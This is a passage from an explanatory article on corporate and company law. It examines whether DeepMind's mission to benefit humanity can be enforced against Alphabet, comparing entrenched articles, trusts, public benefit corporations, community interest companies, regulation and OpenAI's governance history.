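The Pentagon can enforce its contract with Google because it is a party to the contract. Nobody has a similar right on behalf of humanity. Alphabet could create one under company law, but only by giving some power to an outsider.

British law lets any company put a public purpose ahead of its shareholders' profit. But DeepMind Technologies Limited, the British company behind the London lab, has only one shareholder, which Alphabet controls, and that shareholder could drop such a purpose at any time.

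### What the directors must do now

Section 172 of the *Companies Act 2006* requires a director to act in the way he or she honestly believes is most likely to make the company succeed "for the benefit of its members as a whole". The members of a company like DeepMind Technologies are its shareholders. Directors must also consider the long term, employees, suppliers, and the effect on the community and the environment, but the aim is still to benefit the members.

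The same section makes an exception for companies that exist partly or wholly to do something other than benefit their members. Directors of these companies must pursue that other purpose to the same extent. According to the government's notes on the *Companies Act 2006*, any company, not just a charity, can have "unselfish" objectives that override its members' interests.

DeepMind Technologies doesn't appear to use this exception. Its *Directors' Duties under section 172 of the Companies Act*, a statement on Alphabet's investor website, covers only the ordinary duty. The directors quote the mission under "Reputation, community, and environment", just before a sentence about environmental sustainability. If they had a legal duty to benefit humanity, they would surely have explained how they had carried it out.

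These directors don't run the lab. DeepMind's accounts for 2024 name two, Kenneth Yi and Valentine Bohan. The founders left the board when they sold the company, and Companies House's *Company Overview for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED (07386350)* dates the paperwork to 3 February 2014, eight days after Google confirmed the purchase. Managers now make the day-to-day decisions and report on some matters to Alphabet's board. The company's own directors receive the same information.

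### How to delete a purpose

Suppose DeepMind Technologies' articles said that its purpose was to develop AI to benefit humanity, and its directors wanted to test a new model for six more months while Alphabet wanted to release it immediately. The directors could lawfully refuse to release it, even if the delay cost Alphabet billions.

Alphabet could then replace the directors through DeepMind Holdings, the parent company it put between itself and the lab in 2019, which can appoint and remove them, according to Companies House. The new directors would be bound by the same purpose, but the law lets them judge in good faith what it requires. Many people sincerely think that humanity gains from having better AI sooner, and Alphabet would only have to appoint some of them.

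Alphabet could also delete the purpose from DeepMind Technologies' articles. Changing a company's articles normally takes three-quarters of the votes, and DeepMind Technologies has issued only one share, which carries one vote.

A company can entrench a clause, which means making it harder to change. The law firm Myerson's *Entrenchment Provisions in Articles of Association* gives the example of a clause that nobody can change without an outsider's consent. But under section 22 of the Act, *Entrenched provisions of the articles*, the members can still change an entrenched clause if they all agree. ACCA, a professional body for accountants, points out that a company therefore can't make a clause permanent.

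When a company's only member is its parent, "all the members" means the parent. Even if the articles required the consent of the Royal Society, for example, Alphabet could delete the purpose without that consent, because the Royal Society would not be a member.

Now suppose the company issues 99 more shares. Alphabet's holding company holds 99 of the 100, and an independent trust holds the other.

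| Members | Protection for the purpose | Can Alphabet delete it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet's holding company | None | Yes |
| Alphabet's holding company | Entrenched, with an outsider's consent required | Yes, because it is all the members |
| Alphabet's holding company (99 votes) and the trust (1 vote) | None | Yes, with 99% of the votes |
| Alphabet's holding company (99 votes) and the trust (1 vote) | Entrenched, with the trust's consent required | No |

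The trust would need only one share, provided that the articles gave that share a veto. If Alphabet tried to ignore the veto, the trust could go to court, because the articles work much like a contract between a company and its members.

The veto would protect the wording of the purpose better than it would ensure that the company followed it. Alphabet would still choose the directors, so the trust would also need a say in their appointment and enough information to know when to object. Even then, the purpose would bind only DeepMind Technologies and not Google DeepMind, which has no articles that could contain one.

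### Could Alphabet give up that control?

Alphabet is an ordinary corporation under Delaware law, and its directors are supposed to promote its value for shareholders.

The leading modern example is a 2010 case about Craigslist, the classified advertising website. Its controlling shareholders, who were also directors, wanted to protect its community-minded culture from eBay, a minority shareholder, so they adopted a measure that limited eBay's ability to buy or sell shares. A Delaware judge struck the measure down. He didn't object to Craigslist offering most of its services for free, but held that directors of a for-profit corporation couldn't defend a policy that openly aimed not to maximise the company's value for shareholders.

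In practice, directors have wide discretion, because Delaware courts rarely overturn an informed decision by directors who acted in good faith and had nothing personal to gain. Alphabet could defend giving away AlphaFold 2 as good for its reputation and for recruiting scientists, and a six-month delay as a way to avoid lawsuits. Giving an outside trust a permanent veto over its best AI would be harder to justify, but probably not impossible if the directors could show what Alphabet gained, such as keeping researchers who would otherwise leave.

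Alphabet's founders also have more freedom than most owners of public companies. Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold special shares with ten votes each, while other shares have one vote or none. Together they have had just over half of the votes in recent years, so other investors can't outvote them. With the board's approval, they could probably turn Alphabet into a public benefit corporation, because Delaware has required only a simple majority vote for that since 2020.

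Investors can still sell their shares. Nolan reported that Alphabet's share price fell by around 5% on the day the company announced that Hassabis was stepping back and Jeff Dean was leaving. A falling share price matters to a company that pays many of its staff partly in shares. But because Page and Brin control Alphabet, it has less excuse than most companies to say that its shareholders wouldn't allow something.

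### Who could sue?

When Kavukcuoglu took over in August, he told staff that "our mission to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity does not change", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*. In the next sentence he said his primary focus was the plan for Gemini.

Someone who thinks a later version of Gemini has harmed humanity might want to sue Google for abandoning its mission. The mission statement is not a contract with this person, because Google did not promise them anything in return for something. It is also too vague for a judge to apply. If the model had injured them, they might have a claim for the injury, but the mission statement would add little to it.

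An Alphabet investor could argue that the mission statement was misleading and had inflated the share price. US courts usually reject such claims when the statement is a broad aspiration, because they don't think a reasonable investor would rely on it.

Putting the mission in DeepMind Technologies' articles would give its directors a real duty, but there might be no one willing to enforce it. Southgate, in *Company law and corporate governance*, explains that directors owe their duties to the company, so the company can sue them. Alphabet controls the company and would be very unlikely to let it sue directors for following Alphabet's wishes. Shareholders can sometimes bring a claim on a company's behalf, but DeepMind Technologies' only shareholder also belongs to Alphabet.

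The ban on military use in the 2014 terms would be easier to enforce, because it is clear enough for a judge to apply. But a military contract costs the founders no money, so even a founder who had signed the terms in his own name would probably have to ask for a court order to stop Google, and a judge could refuse. Suleyman is in the best position to try because he no longer works for Google, though Google would certainly point out that he later joined Microsoft.

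If English law governs the sale of DeepMind, members of the public could in theory enforce a contract term meant to benefit humanity, but they would probably fail. Since 1999, English law has let outsiders enforce a term meant to benefit them if the contract identifies them by name or as part of a group, and "humanity" is a group that includes everyone. But companies routinely exclude this right from their contracts, and a court would be very reluctant to conclude that Google had meant to let anyone in the world sue it.

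### Where the money comes from

Even if the trust had its veto and a say over the directors, DeepMind Technologies would still depend on Alphabet for almost everything else. The 2019 figures come from Bloomberg's *Google's DeepMind AI Research Costs Stretch Into the Billions* (2020), and the later ones from the company's 2024 accounts.

| | 2019 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | £266 million | £1,527 million | £1,325 million |
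| Profit or loss after tax | £477 million loss | £113 million profit | £174 million profit |
| Large transfers to or from its owner | Google's Irish unit waived a £1.1 billion loan | DeepMind paid a £175 million dividend | None |

DeepMind Technologies moved from loss to profit, but all of its revenue in 2023 and 2024 came from other Alphabet companies. They pay it for research at a price that covers its costs plus a margin. Based on the accounts, the margin was about 10% of costs in 2023 and 19% in 2024. Tax rules limit how far Alphabet can adjust the price, since companies in the same group are supposed to charge each other roughly what unrelated companies would pay. Even so, the profit is very weak evidence that the lab could survive without Alphabet.

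While DeepMind was making losses, Google's Irish unit waived its loan to the company, including the interest. The amount waived was more than twice DeepMind's loss for 2019. DeepMind's 2024 accounts still include a "capital contribution" of £1,115 million, which is probably the same money.

Google LLC also promises to support the company financially for at least twelve months after each set of accounts. The directors rely on this promise when they state that the company can keep operating. At the end of 2024, about two-thirds of its £687 million in assets was money that other Alphabet companies owed it. Its equipment and furniture were worth £176,000.

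It doesn't even employ the researchers. Other Alphabet companies do, and they charged it £1,012 million for staff and related costs in 2024.

So Alphabet could get around the trust by buying no more research from DeepMind Technologies and assigning the researchers to another subsidiary. The trust would then have a veto over the purpose of a company with no staff or customers. To prevent this, the articles would need to come with a long-term contract guaranteeing the company money, computers and staff. The founders sought long-term funding in their 2018 term sheet, perhaps for this reason.

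### Other legal forms

A different kind of company could solve some of these problems. The table compares the main options.

| Option | Whom it binds | Who can enforce it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company limited by guarantee | The company and its directors | Its members | Alphabet could be the only member |
| Community interest company | The company and its directors | A government regulator | Alphabet could stop funding it |
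| Public benefit corporation | Directors, who must balance profit and purpose | Shareholders with large enough stakes | The public can't sue |
| Outside trust with a veto | The company and Alphabet as its shareholder | The trustees | Trustees may lack information, or the will to fight |
| Regulation | Every company the law covers | The state | It usually sets minimum standards of conduct |

A company limited by guarantee wouldn't by itself free DeepMind from Alphabet, because its members can have the same powers over it as shareholders.

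Alphabet has owned a DeepMind company of this kind. Menna's *DEEPMIND LABS LIMITED*, a copy of register data, lists a company limited by guarantee that Alphabet created on 30 August 2019, while DeepMind's founders were negotiating for independence. Alphabet controlled it until DeepMind Holdings took over that November. In July 2021, three months after the talks ended, two directors left and Bohan joined. Liquidators began closing the company in June 2023, and it ceased to exist in March 2025.

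Judging by the dates, Alphabet might have created DeepMind Labs as a possible home for a more independent lab. DeepMind Labs could also have had a routine administrative purpose, and the register doesn't show which. Either way, it had no shareholders and Alphabet controlled it completely.

A community interest company would be harder for Alphabet to undo. This is a British legal form for businesses that serve the community. The law limits how much profit these companies can pay to investors, and they can't give their assets to their owners or turn back into ordinary companies. A regulator can also remove their directors. It would be an odd form for an AI lab that costs more than £1 billion a year, and the regulator mostly deals with much smaller organisations. But Google could still pay the company a fair price for research, and a sole shareholder couldn't vote to remove its public purpose.

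Regulation is the only option in the table that doesn't require Alphabet's consent. California's SB 53, for example, applies to Google whatever its articles contain. But such laws mostly require companies to avoid or disclose serious risks. No regulator is likely to order Google to give away the next AlphaFold or spend more on malaria, so regulation is better suited to enforcing the "responsibly" part of the mission than the "benefit humanity" part.

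### Discovery Loop

Discovery Loop, the company that Jeff Dean left Google to start, is a public benefit corporation. This form protects directors who give up some profit for the company's stated purpose. It helps outsiders less, because under Delaware law only shareholders can sue over how directors balance profit and purpose, and those suing must normally hold at least 2% of the shares together.

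Discovery Loop has several investors, so Alphabet is unlikely to be able to rewrite the company's purpose alone. Radical Ventures and Khosla Ventures led its first funding round, and Alphabet was one of four other participants, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026), the law firm that advised on the launch. If Alphabet had kept Discovery Loop as a wholly owned subsidiary, Alphabet would have been the only shareholder able to sue.

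Dean hoped that leaving a public company would bring freedom from financial pressure. Whether it does probably depends more on Discovery Loop's investors than on its legal form. A few private investors can agree in advance to accept lower profits, while Alphabet would have to persuade its public shareholders. Still, most of Discovery Loop's backers are venture capital firms, which exist to make money.

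The company also has a long-term agreement to use Alphabet's computers. It plans to automate whole cycles of scientific experiments with AI, which will take enormous computing power, so Alphabet may have more influence as a supplier than as an investor.

Alphabet agreed with Dean to support a company with a public purpose without owning all of it, an arrangement similar to the one it had refused DeepMind's founders. But Alphabet gave up much less this time. Discovery Loop was new and had no products that Google depended on, whereas DeepMind's independence would have taken away something Google already owned.

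Public benefit corporations can also be fierce competitors. SiliconANGLE's *Google reveals big shakeup in its AI teams as Jeff Dean leaves* (2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations.

### What about OpenAI?

OpenAI's experience is a reason to doubt that any of this would work. Its nonprofit board used its legal power to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023, but the staff's threat to leave forced it to take him back.

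DeepMind would be even more exposed to this problem. OpenAI's staff had to threaten to join Microsoft, but the researchers who work for DeepMind Technologies are already employees of other Alphabet companies. If DeepMind's board defied Alphabet, the researchers could keep the same jobs and stop working for DeepMind.

But OpenAI's legal purpose mattered again when the company wanted to restructure so that the nonprofit would no longer control its business. Because the nonprofit was a charity, the attorneys general of California and Delaware had the power to object. In May 2025, after talks with both, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. When OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation that October, the nonprofit kept the right to appoint the corporation's directors.

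Critics argue that this control is weaker than it looks, since most of the same people sit on both boards. But the attorneys general won concessions that the 2023 board probably could not have won by itself. They didn't depend on the staff's loyalty or Microsoft's computers, and they had a legal duty to protect the charity's purpose. DeepMind has never been a charity, so no attorney general has had a duty to check whether it still benefits humanity.
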